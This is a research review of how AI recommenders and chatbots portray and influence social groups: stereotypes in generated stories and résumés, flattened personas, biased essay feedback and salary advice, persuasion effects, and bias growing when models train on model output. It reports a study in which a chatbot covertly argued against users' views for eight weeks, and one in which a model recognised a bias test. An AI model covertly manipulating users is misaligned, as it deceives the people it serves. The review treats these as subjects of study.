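The same difficulty affects claims that social media persuade people they have ADHD or autism. Karasavva and colleagues (2025), in *A double-edged hashtag*, asked clinical psychologists to assess 100 popular TikTok videos about ADHD. Fewer than half of the claims about symptoms matched the diagnostic criteria. In a survey of 843 students, those who watched more of this content tended to overestimate how common ADHD is.

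These findings suggest that the videos could spread a broader idea of ADHD than the one doctors use. They do not show that watching the videos caused anyone to adopt the label. People who already suspect they have ADHD, some of them correctly, are likely to seek out such videos, and the recommender will then show them more.

A feed could still contribute to a social loop. If people who recognise themselves in a video start describing their lives in its terms, other viewers will meet more examples of the broader category, and doctors will see more patients who describe themselves that way. To show this, researchers would need to know how people described themselves before they saw the videos, and compare those viewers with similar people who did not see the videos.

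### Keeping people as they are

Talaifar and Lowery argue in *The Self in Digital Environments* that predictive algorithms keep people from changing, a possible effect that before-and-after comparisons would miss. Recommenders rely on what users and similar people have chosen before, so users encounter fewer things that might lead them in a new direction. They expect people to become more alike and people's views of themselves to become more stable. They also point to a commercial motive, since a customer's profile stays useful to advertisers for longer if the customer does not change.

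Talaifar and Lowery's article is a review, and much of its evidence concerns related matters such as privacy and online harassment. The hot chocolate experiment offers some support, because a believable label moved people further in the direction they already leaned. The TikTok users who retrained their feeds are evidence on the other side, though Talaifar and Lowery think such efforts have had limited success against the platforms' default settings.

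If they are right, a teenager whose feed is full of make-up videos might give the same answers about herself at 15 and at 18, so a survey would record no effect. The feed might still have kept her from developing an interest in engineering, but this would show only if similar girls with a more varied feed did develop one.

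## What do chatbots say about groups, and do users absorb it?

A chatbot can describe people in words, whereas a video feed can influence them without describing them. In one large test, all 23 recent models wrote stories that contained harmful stereotypes. In other experiments, chatbots changed people's opinions, their writing and, slightly, how they rated their own personalities. None of these studies tested whether members of a group adopt a chatbot's stereotype of that group.

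### Three ways to get a group wrong

A chatbot's portrayal of a group can have the wrong average, show too little variety, or describe the group as outsiders see it. Suppose researchers ask 100 blind people how hard their daily lives are, from 1 (easy) to 5 (very hard). The answers range from 1 to 5 and average 3. The researchers then ask a chatbot to answer the same question 100 times as a blind person.

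- The average is wrong if the chatbot's answers average 4.5, which makes blind people's lives seem harder than they are.
- There is too little variety if the chatbot answers 3 every time. The average is right, but the people who find life easy or very hard have disappeared.
- The chatbot takes an outsider's view if its numbers match perfectly but its reasons are ones that a sighted person would imagine. It might write about missing sunsets, when the blind people mostly complained about websites that don't work with their screen readers.

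Comparing a chatbot's average answer with a group's average answer shows only whether the chatbot gets the average wrong. Researchers have to compare how widely the answers spread to see whether the chatbot understates the variety within the group. To see whether it describes blind people as sighted people imagine them, researchers also have to ask sighted people to answer as if they were blind, then check whether the chatbot's answers are closer to theirs or to those of blind people.

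### Stereotypes in stories and résumés

Stanford University (2025) describes research in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for invented men and women. On average, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men, a stereotype the researchers consider inaccurate.

Sometimes the fault appears only across many outputs. University of Washington (2026) reports a study in which AI models wrote stories about animals. Claude produced the highest share of female characters, at only 4 per cent. The characters were male in 63 per cent of Gemini's responses and 65 per cent of GPT-5.1's, and neutral in 85 per cent of Olmo's. An invented bear can be either sex, so no single story is wrong, and a child who reads one would have no reason to notice the imbalance.

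Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns on a much larger scale in *StereoTales*. They wrote 2,844 prompts in each of ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and placed the character in one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Each of 23 models wrote a short story for every prompt, producing about 650,000 stories. Three language models then read the stories and recorded the characters' other attributes.

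The researchers looked for characteristics that appeared together at least twice as often as expected. For example, if 5 per cent of all characters worked in finance but 15 per cent of Jewish characters did, the ratio would be 3 and the association would count. They found 1,580 associations that met this standard and were unlikely to be due to chance. They then asked 247 people in the UK to rate whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, and classed an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

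Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, along with about 200 harmless ones. All of them linked non-binary characters to the arts and creative industries, 12 linked Jewish characters to finance, and three linked women to administrative jobs. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, so someone who switches to another company's chatbot would still encounter many of the same stereotypes.

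An association can be harmful even if it is accurate on average. The ratio compares a model's Jewish characters with its other characters, not with real Jewish people, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If women hold most administrative jobs, a model that gives those jobs to women in its stories may be about right on average and still reinforce a stereotype.

The stereotypes also varied with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Harmful associations with Christians were more common in the seven languages whose speakers are mostly Christian than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the English word "Christian" may evoke a working-class Latin American immigrant, along with the stereotypes about such people.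 Models could therefore portray the same group differently in different countries. All the raters were in the UK, so they may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

### Too little variety

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people, in response to proposals that researchers use AI in place of human survey participants. They chose 16 identities, including Black women, white men, non-binary people, baby boomers and people with impaired vision, and told each model to speak from the perspective of such a person living in America. For each identity, they collected 100 answers per question from each model and 100 from people with that identity.

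The models' answers were less varied than the human ones on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, such as how hard life seemed for the speaker, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Asked what it was like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns. The human answers were more complicated, including one from a person who uses both "he" and "they".

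Wang and colleagues blame the way language models learn. Models train by predicting the next word of existing text, which they argue rewards models for giving the most likely answer. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group would answer "yes" to a question and 30 per cent "no". The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next word. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.9 averages 0.76. So in principle, this training favours a model that reproduces the minority's answer at its true frequency.

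Some of the flattening may come from later training, in which companies adjust a model to give answers that people approve of. Wang and colleagues suspect this of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose answers varied especially little. But a model whose developers had removed moralising examples from its training data also gave answers that were too uniform, so later training doesn't fully explain the problem either.

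The researchers tried to restore variety by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. When they raised it from the usual 1 to 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense. Its answers then contained as many unusual word sequences as the human ones but still covered a narrower range of meanings.

A model can also leave out some members of a group. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Do language models have an issue with gender*, models are very likely to complete the phrase "The person that has testosterone is" with "a man". But women with polycystic ovary syndrome may also have high testosterone, as may some trans women and intersex people. All the models tested had learned to treat gender as two categories fixed by biology, and larger models did so more strongly.

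Models' narrower portrayals of groups may rely on stereotypes. Penn State describes a study in which chatbots answered questions about themselves while playing people of different backgrounds. A chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, natural hair care and social justice. The chatbots used such racial markers more than real people with similar backgrounds did.

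### The outsider's view

To test for an outsider's view, Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. They then checked whether each model's answers were closer to these imitations or to what members of the group had written about themselves.

GPT-4 generated an answer to a question about immigration in the voice of a person with impaired vision. The answer said the person's views were rooted in sounds and descriptions because they couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Blind people have opinions about immigration for the same kinds of reasons as anyone else, but a sighted person might imagine that blindness works the way the answer describes.

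For each identity, the researchers used four models and six measures of similarity. These are the percentages of comparisons in which the model's answers were reliably closer to the outsiders' imitations:

| Identity | "What is it like to be…?" | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 96 | 31 |
| Person with impaired vision | 75 | 56 |
| Non-binary person | 67 | 67 |

The problem was less common for some other groups, and it did not appear when the models only had to judge whether a message was offensive. The six measures also overlap, so they aren't six independent tests.

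Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely records who wrote it. Text that contains the words "a blind person" is often written by someone who can see. White people seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it may come from others. To get around this, they replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. For Black men and women, most models' answers moved closer to what members of the group had said, though they still didn't fully match.

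These experiments took place in 2023, and all four models are now old. Wang and colleagues expected the faults to persist in any model that learns mainly by predicting online text, but they made no claim about models that learn in other ways. They also connected the outsider's view to an old worry that members of a marginalised group may come to see themselves as the dominant group sees them, but they did not test whether chatbots cause this.

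### Replies that depend on the user

A chatbot can also treat members of a group differently without describing the group. To study this in *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used features that earlier research had found to be more common in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I" instead of "we".

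Four models then answered both versions. Requests in the style associated with women generally produced plainer, less formal documents, with shorter words and easier sentences. The difference was clearest for emails and job applications. The complexity of a request explained at most 34 per cent of the variation in the complexity of the reply, so the models weren't simply copying the user. The replies were also equally polite, even though the requests differed in politeness.

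When the researchers asked the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, the name had almost no effect. The results fit better with models responding to the style itself than with Van Koevering and Field's suggestion that models may be using it as a stand-in for gender. If a model were inferring gender and acting on it, a woman's name should have made some difference too. A response to style would affect anyone who writes that way, and women more often than men.

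It's also unclear how much users lose. A plain email may be better than an elaborate one, and "let's compose an email together" could reasonably mean the user wants to collaborate on a draft. Raters found the rewritten requests a little less realistic than genuine ones. Still, someone who applies for a job with a less formal letter may seem less qualified without knowing why.

Van Koevering and Field raise the possibility that users might adapt by dropping their hedges and writing more directly, which would make women's requests look more like men's. This would be destabilising feedback, but they leave the question of whether it happens to future work.

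Stating an identity outright can have clearer effects. WIA Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism* describes a Stanford study in which four models gave feedback on 600 middle school essays. The researchers resubmitted each essay with different information about the writer, such as race, gender or a learning disability. Essays attributed to girls received more praise and less constructive criticism than the same essays attributed to boys. Fox News reports the same pattern for pupils described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, unmotivated or learning-disabled. The models used the word "powerful" only for Black pupils.

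If criticism helps pupils write better, this feedback could make low expectations self-fulfilling, as teachers' expectations sometimes are. The study measured what the models wrote, not whether any pupil's writing suffered.

### Are newer models fairer?

Le Jeune and colleagues report that Claude Opus scored 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a standard question-answering test of social bias. But such tests mostly measure whether a model can recognise a stereotype. When models wrote stories, the more capable ones produced no fewer harmful associations than less capable ones.

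Telling a model to avoid stereotypical characters reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking it for diverse and inclusive characters did not. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason step by step before answering also cut their bias on association tests, by up to 91 per cent in some settings, though the effect varied with the model and the topic.

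Progress may also be uneven across groups. Le Jeune and colleagues had the models rate how harmful the associations were. The models' ratings matched human ratings fairly well overall, but they underestimated the harm in stereotypes about age, religion and income. They slightly overestimated it for gender, which has long been a focus of AI fairness research.

A model that gives fair answers may still process information that fits a stereotype differently from information that contradicts it. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test in which people sort words and faces as fast as they can. People are usually slower when they have to pair a group with something that contradicts a stereotype. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the researchers measured the length of this working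 instead of the time.

Researchers told five models to sort men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", or the other way round, and then gave them one name at a time. The model o3-mini used 53 per cent more reasoning, on average, when the instruction went against the usual association. Three of the other four models showed the same pattern on most of the ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse on race and gender, and often wrote in its reasoning that it had recognised the test.

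The models that needed more reasoning to pair women with careers also needed more to pair insects with pleasant words. The extra reasoning therefore shows that a pairing is unusual in the model's training, but it doesn't show that the model would describe women as homemakers. Users who see only the answer would not encounter the difference unless it also changed what the model wrote. Lee and Lai cite evidence by Bai and colleagues that a related test predicts biased decisions, so the hidden pattern may sometimes affect what a model decides. Lee and Lai's findings are also compatible with reasoning being beneficial, since a model could reason longer about an unfamiliar pairing and still give a fairer answer.

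### Do users take on a chatbot's personality?

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a chatbot changes how people see themselves. They recruited 110 adults in the United States, of whom 92 completed the study. Participants first rated themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 personality traits, 12 positive and eight negative. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to 15 minutes and rated themselves again on the same traits.

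The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half to discuss impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. To measure the chatbot's personality, the researchers had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the results. Participants' impressions of the chatbot closely matched these ratings.

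To see whether people had moved towards the chatbot, the researchers added up the differences between each person's ratings and GPT-4o's. Suppose there were only two traits, and that someone rates herself 60 for cheerfulness and 40 for organisation while the chatbot scores 90 and 80. The distance is 30 + 40 = 70. If she later rates herself 65 and 42, it falls to 25 + 38 = 63. These are the actual results, converted to the average distance per trait:

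| Topic | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 20.9 | 19.2 | −1.8 |
| Impersonal | 22.7 | 21.9 | −0.8 |

Only the group that discussed personal topics showed a statistically reliable change. The change was small, less than two points on a 100-point scale, but it came from one conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average. People who talked longer tended to change more. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

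Only about 0.6 per cent of the exchanges with the chatbot mentioned any of the traits, so direct feedback about users' personalities can't explain much of the effect. Li and colleagues think people picked up the chatbot's personality from its language and, without realising it, came to see themselves as more similar to it. Psychologists have found the same thing in conversations between people.

Participants also became more alike. The average difference between two people in the personal group fell from 26.6 to 25.3 points per trait. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the researchers compared 1,035 pairs drawn from only 46 people. Each person appears in 45 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

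Other explanations are possible. The study had no group that just waited and filled in the questionnaire again. The impersonal group partly makes up for this, since its members also answered twice and changed less. But talking about their hopes may put people in a better mood than talking about cats. If GPT-4o gave itself high scores for positive traits and low scores for negative ones, anyone who felt better about themselves would seem to have moved towards it. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have matched a general idea of what AI is like. Nobody measured the participants again later, so the effect may have faded within hours.

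Even if the effect lasts, it isn't the same as adopting a stereotype. Suppose that women rate themselves 60 for warmth on average, men rate themselves 50, and the chatbot scores 90. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot, women reach 63 and men 54. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, even though women now rate themselves closer to the stereotype that women are warm. A chatbot with one personality for everyone would tend to make groups more alike. To push them apart, it would have to treat them differently, as the models did when they gave feedback to boys and girls.

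### Writing suggestions

A chatbot's influence on what people write is easier to see. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about topics related to their cultures, with and without AI text suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and changed what they wrote about. Americans also gained more efficiency from the suggestions than Indians did.

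In one respect this change runs against hardening, because the Indian writers moved away from a distinctively Indian way of writing rather than towards a stereotype of it. But the change could still erase differences between cultures. If thousands of Indian writers accepted suggestions from the same system, their writing might also become more alike.

Accepting a suggestion doesn't show that a writer sees herself differently. She may accept it because it's quicker than typing, and return to her usual style when suggestions are turned off. But readers see only the text, not her reasons. If she publishes the text, it becomes part of what other people, and perhaps later models, learn about how Indians write.

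### Open and covert persuasion

Chatbots are very good at changing people's opinions when they openly try to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics and prepared in advance. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Much of the systems' advantage seems to come from supplying information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

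In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in people's opinions remained a month after they talked with GPT-4o.

People may also put up less resistance to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

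A stereotype in an ordinary reply works differently, because the chatbot isn't openly arguing for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

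Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The covert version probably had less effect because people don't often talk to a chatbot about economic policy, which gave it few chances to argue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models that researchers told to argue for one side changed people's views, but that the models' normal, informative replies had no detectable effect.

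These results should lower expectations of how much an occasional stereotype could change someone. Even if the covert effect repeated every eight weeks and never faded, it would add up to only about 0.22 standard deviations in a year. Nobody has shown that it would add up at all, and the effects of teachers' expectations were more likely to fade than to build.

But stereotypes about identity could influence users more than arguments about economic policy, because they often match what people already believe, whereas the covert chatbot argued against it. Behavioural advertising changed people's views of themselves when the label fitted a tendency they already had. Identity can also come up in many more conversations, since a chatbot's answers about careers, health, children or a short story may all contain assumptions about women. Users who have never thought about these assumptions may not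 question them.

### Does anyone adopt a chatbot's stereotype of their own group?

None of these studies measures whether users absorb what chatbots say about groups. The research on stories and résumés records what models write and involved no users. Li and colleagues measured how people saw themselves, but the chatbot's personality was not a stereotype of any group. The persuasion experiments tested opinions about policies and similar questions, and none reports whether women, Muslims or disabled people came to see themselves as a chatbot portrays them.

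Evidence that chatbots stereotype women and that users drift towards chatbots does not show that women drift towards the stereotype. The participants in Li and colleagues' experiment seem to have moved towards the chatbot's own personality, which might be confident and organised even if the women in its stories were timid secretaries. People may also reject a description of their group, especially if they think it unfair.

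Chatbots may be more likely to reshape a group through practical advice than by changing its members' self-image. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) describes a test of five models that recommended lower salary requests to women than to men with identical qualifications. The evidence is mixed, since Kearney, Binns and Gal found that models recommended higher salaries for women. But a woman who received the lower figure could take it for the market rate and ask for it, without believing anything new about herself or other women. If many women did so, their pay would fall further behind men's, and later salary data would seem to support the advice. The researchers recorded what the models recommended but did not study actual salary negotiations.

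## What happens when models learn from text that models wrote?

A model that learns from other models' text may describe a group more narrowly than earlier models did, even if nobody in the group has changed. In experiments, training on model outputs has strengthened gender and political biases, and in one case it removed a minority from the data. The result depends largely on how much human-made data developers keep, how well models reproduce the variety in that data, and which outputs people choose to publish.

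### From a web page to a training set

Suppose a travel company asks a chatbot for an article about a Muslim neighbourhood. The article can reach a later model in four steps:

1. **Publication.** The company puts the article on its website, with or without changes.
2. **Collection.** A program copies the page into an archive. The non-profit organisation Common Crawl does this for billions of pages, roughly once a month.
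3. **Filtering.** Developers extract the text from the archive and throw out pages they don't want.
4. **Training.** A new model learns from the remaining text, including whatever the article implied about Muslims.

Nobody in the neighbourhood has to read the article for this to happen.

Developers also train models directly on data produced by other models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives several examples. The language model Orca learned from answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4, Phi-3 relied heavily on text from larger models, and the image generator DALL·E 3 learned from captions that another model had rewritten.

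### How much of the web do models write?

Several recent studies have used detectors, programs that look for patterns more common in AI text than in human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports the marketing agency Graphite's count of new articles.

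| Source | What was counted | Date | Share written or edited by AI (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24 |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35 |
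| Axios | New English articles and lists, mostly by AI | Early 2026 | About 50 |

New pages have higher shares of AI text because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. The two figures for all English pages, 10 and 33 per cent, are harder to reconcile because both teams used Common Crawl and the Open Pangram detector. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, left out pages with very little text, and corrected for AI text that detectors miss and human text they wrongly flag. If the correction explains most of the gap, the higher figure depends heavily on how much AI text the researchers think the detectors miss.

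The 35 per cent figure for recent pages has a different weakness. Pew Research Center, which published the study, found dates on only 10 to 15 per cent of pages, and those pages may not be typical.

Visokay and colleagues found that the overall AI share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. These findings are compatible because a steady flow of AI articles keeps raising the overall share.

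Developers who choose their sources carefully will collect less text that AI wrote or edited. In August 2026, such text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-linked sites, 11.6 per cent of pages from the most-linked sites, and about 6 per cent of pages from American government and university sites. These counts cover every subject, so they don't show how much of the writing about a particular group, such as disabled people, comes from models.

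The AI text also differs from human text in ways that could affect how groups are portrayed. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and much more positive in tone. They found no reliable loss of variety in writing style. But they compared the longest paragraph from each page, whatever its topic. Companies may use AI more for certain topics, such as product descriptions, which could explain some of the differences.

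Developers can try to keep AI text out of their training data with detectors or with watermarks, which are hidden patterns added to a model's output to identify it. Dolezal and colleagues warn that detectors can't judge very short texts and that people can easily get around watermarks. They suggest cryptographic records to show that a person wrote something. They also expect AI text on the web to affect mainly pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later stages mostly use data that developers generate for the purpose.

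### Why do rare cases disappear first?

Rare cases can disappear from training data by chance. In the study of how models portray identity groups, one non-binary person used both "he" and "they". Suppose that 1 in 100 accounts by non-binary people mentions using both pronouns, and that a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If a developer trains a second model on 100 of the first model's accounts, there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them mentions it. The second model would then have no example to learn from, and neither would its successors unless developers added new human accounts. A feature that appears in half of the accounts has almost no chance of disappearing this way.

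Real training sets are far larger than 100 texts. But they may contain only a handful of accounts by deaf Muslim women or gay farmers, so chance still matters for people who are unusual within a small group.

Rare cases also disappear because models often favour likely outputs. Setting a model's temperature to 0.5 squares the probability of each option, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that 30 per cent of blind people in the training data describe their daily lives as easy and 70 per cent describe them as hard. If the model chooses between those two answers at this setting, it will output "easy" about 16 per cent of the time (0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²)). A second model that learns only from these answers and uses the same setting will output "easy" about 3 per cent of the time, and a third that learns only from the second's answers will do so about 0.1 per cent of the time.

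The portrayal has become more one-sided, although 30 per cent of blind people still find their lives easy. At a temperature of 1, the model would keep the original probabilities, and the share portrayed that way would stay at 30 per cent, apart from random variation.

### Does keeping human data prevent collapse?

"Model collapse" is the loss of quality and variety over successive generations of models. The idea became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in Nature. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes how the data lose their "tails", the rare cases at the edges, until the outputs converge on a single point.

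In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human data and adding the models' outputs to it. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 human texts, and each model writes 1,000 more. If each new model learns only from the latest 1,000, the human texts are gone after one round and errors build up. If the developer keeps everything, the tenth new model learns from 11,000 texts. The latest batch is 9 per cent of the total, so its errors have much less influence.

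Keeping human data may not fully solve the problem. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) tested small language models over many generations and found that adding fresh human data slowed the decline but did not stop it. These results concern quality and variety in general, and a model could avoid collapse and still become more biased.

Both sides of this debate mostly studied one model learning from its own outputs, but the web contains text from many models. Wei and colleagues therefore analysed networks in which each model learns from its own human data and from other models' outputs. They proved that such a network settles near a stable state if each model gives those outputs little enough weight. The safe weight is lower when models respond strongly to one another, because errors can then travel around the network and grow.

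They also found that the models become more alike. Suppose that women are 30 per cent of the engineers in company A's human data and 50 per cent in company B's. Each company trains its model with equal weight on its own human data and the other model's latest outputs. The percentages in the two models' outputs, *a* and *b*, settle where *a* = (30 + *b*) / 2 and *b* = (50 + *a*) / 2, which gives about 37 and 43. The gap falls from 20 points to under 7, and the average stays at 40. Someone who switched from one company's chatbot to the other's would notice less difference, but neither chatbot's portrayal of engineers would have grown steadily more stereotyped.

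Wei and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data points and a standard set of small photographs. Text about people may behave differently.

### When does feedback strengthen a stereotype?

Training models on model output strengthens a stereotype when the models exaggerate the patterns in their training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) illustrates this with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A program that always picks the most likely label will call every new woman a nurse. If it labels as many new photographs as there were old ones, 83 per cent of the combined set will be labelled "nurse".

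If 67 per cent of nurses are women, a program that randomly labels two-thirds of new nurses as women would keep the recorded share at 67 per cent, but it would be right about individuals only 56 per cent of the time. A program that labels every new nurse a woman would be right 67 per cent of the time. Developers who want the most accurate labels therefore have a reason to choose the program that strengthens the stereotype.

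Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far bias can grow. Suppose that each newly trained model's bias is within δ of the bias in its training data, and that each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model. Under their assumptions, the total increase in bias cannot exceed δ(*m* + *k*) / *m*. If models label 80 per cent of the new examples, the limit is 5δ, and if they label half, it is 2δ. Feedback therefore adds little bias if models closely match the bias in their data and people keep labelling a reasonable share of the new examples.

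Their experiment on gender did not meet the first condition. They used photographs of activities, such as cooking, that the dataset associated more with women. Women appeared in 70 per cent of these photographs, but the first model labelled 90 per cent as female. With δ at about 20 points, even the lower limit of 40 points allowed the share labelled female to reach 100 per cent. After 16 rounds, it reached 97 per cent when models labelled most of the new photographs and 95 per cent when they labelled half. For activities the dataset associated with men, the share labelled male rose.

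Most of this increase happened before any feedback, when the first model raised the figure from 70 per cent to 90. The loop added only another 5 to 7 points, though there was little room left below 100 per cent. Taori and Hashimoto kept the human photographs and labels in the same proportions throughout, so the women and men in the pictures could not have caused the change.

Bias can also fall. In a similar test with the language model GPT-2, the researchers measured how often its text was toxic. The share stayed at 14.5 per cent when the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, leaving out the least likely ones, but fell by about 3 points to 11.5 per cent when it searched for the most likely whole passage. Chatbots usually use the first method, which should make them more stable than the image-labelling program, but settings that strongly favour likely words would bring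 back some of the instability.

Wyllie and colleagues studied longer chains, in which each model learned at least partly from its predecessor's outputs or labels. The models lost accuracy and fairness even when the original dataset was unbiased. In a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell by 15 per cent and the minority group disappeared completely from the data, so a developer who saw only the latest data would find no sign that the group existed.

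### Can bias grow without collapse?

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a loop that also simulated users' reactions, without involving real users. "Performative" refers to performative prediction, in which using a prediction changes the thing predicted. The researchers assumed that people leave a service that works badly for them, so they gradually reduced the disadvantaged group's share of the prompts.

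In one experiment, the model Llama 3.1 continued American news articles, and a classifier judged whether each continuation leaned left or right. Left-leaning articles played the part of the disadvantaged group. Each new version learned from the previous version's continuations, while a comparison model learned from real articles with the same shrinking share of left-leaning ones. Half of the articles in the final test leaned each way, so an unbiased model should score about 50. These are the percentages of continuations that leaned right:

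| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| The model's own text | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |

The share rose by about 15 percentage points when the model trained on its own text and by only 4 when it trained on real articles. Most of the increase therefore came from learning from model-written text, and only a small part from the simulated loss of users. When the researchers retrained the original model in each round, instead of continuing from the latest version, the share reached 64.9 per cent.

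Keeping the older data slowed the growth of this bias but didn't stop it. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports a similar result for GPT-2, which became more right-leaning even when the researchers had brought collapse under control. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' remedy may therefore preserve the quality of a model's writing while still letting its portrayal of a group become more stereotyped. But both experiments measured political slant, and stereotypes about identity may behave differently.

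Wang and colleagues also measured performance gaps, using easy and hard mathematics problems as the two groups. The gap shrank, but largely because the models became worse at mathematics. If a chatbot's advice to men and women became equally poor, the change would look like an improvement on a test that measured only the gap.

### Passing faces between models

Portrayals can also shift when models exchange outputs without any retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave photographs of people to the model LLaVA and asked it to describe their emotion or activity in no more than 60 words. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 then made a new picture from the description.

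The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, so the generator had to fill these in. It generally made people younger and showed more of those expressing emotions as women. In RAF-DB, a dataset of close-up faces, women's share of the happy faces rose from 59 to 92 per cent after a single exchange, and the share who looked Asian fell from 16.4 to 0.65 per cent. Some changes went against stereotypes. For example, the generator produced more women playing sport than the original photographs contained, although people often associate sport with men.

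The researchers also checked how often LLaVA recognised happiness. PHASE, their other dataset, shows people in everyday scenes.

| Dataset and stage | Women (per cent correct) | Men (per cent correct) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHASE, original | 87.6 | 76.6 | 11.0 |
| PHASE, after the exchange | 81.2 | 76.4 | 4.9 |
| RAF-DB, original | 84.7 | 82.7 | 1.9 |
| RAF-DB, after the exchange | 53.4 | 46.8 | 6.5 |

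In PHASE, the gap shrank because LLaVA became worse at recognising women's happiness, while its accuracy for men hardly changed. In RAF-DB, the gap grew because LLaVA became much worse for both, and slightly more so for men. The number of happy men in RAF-DB also fell from 1,771 to 252, so the results at the two stages come from very different sets of pictures.

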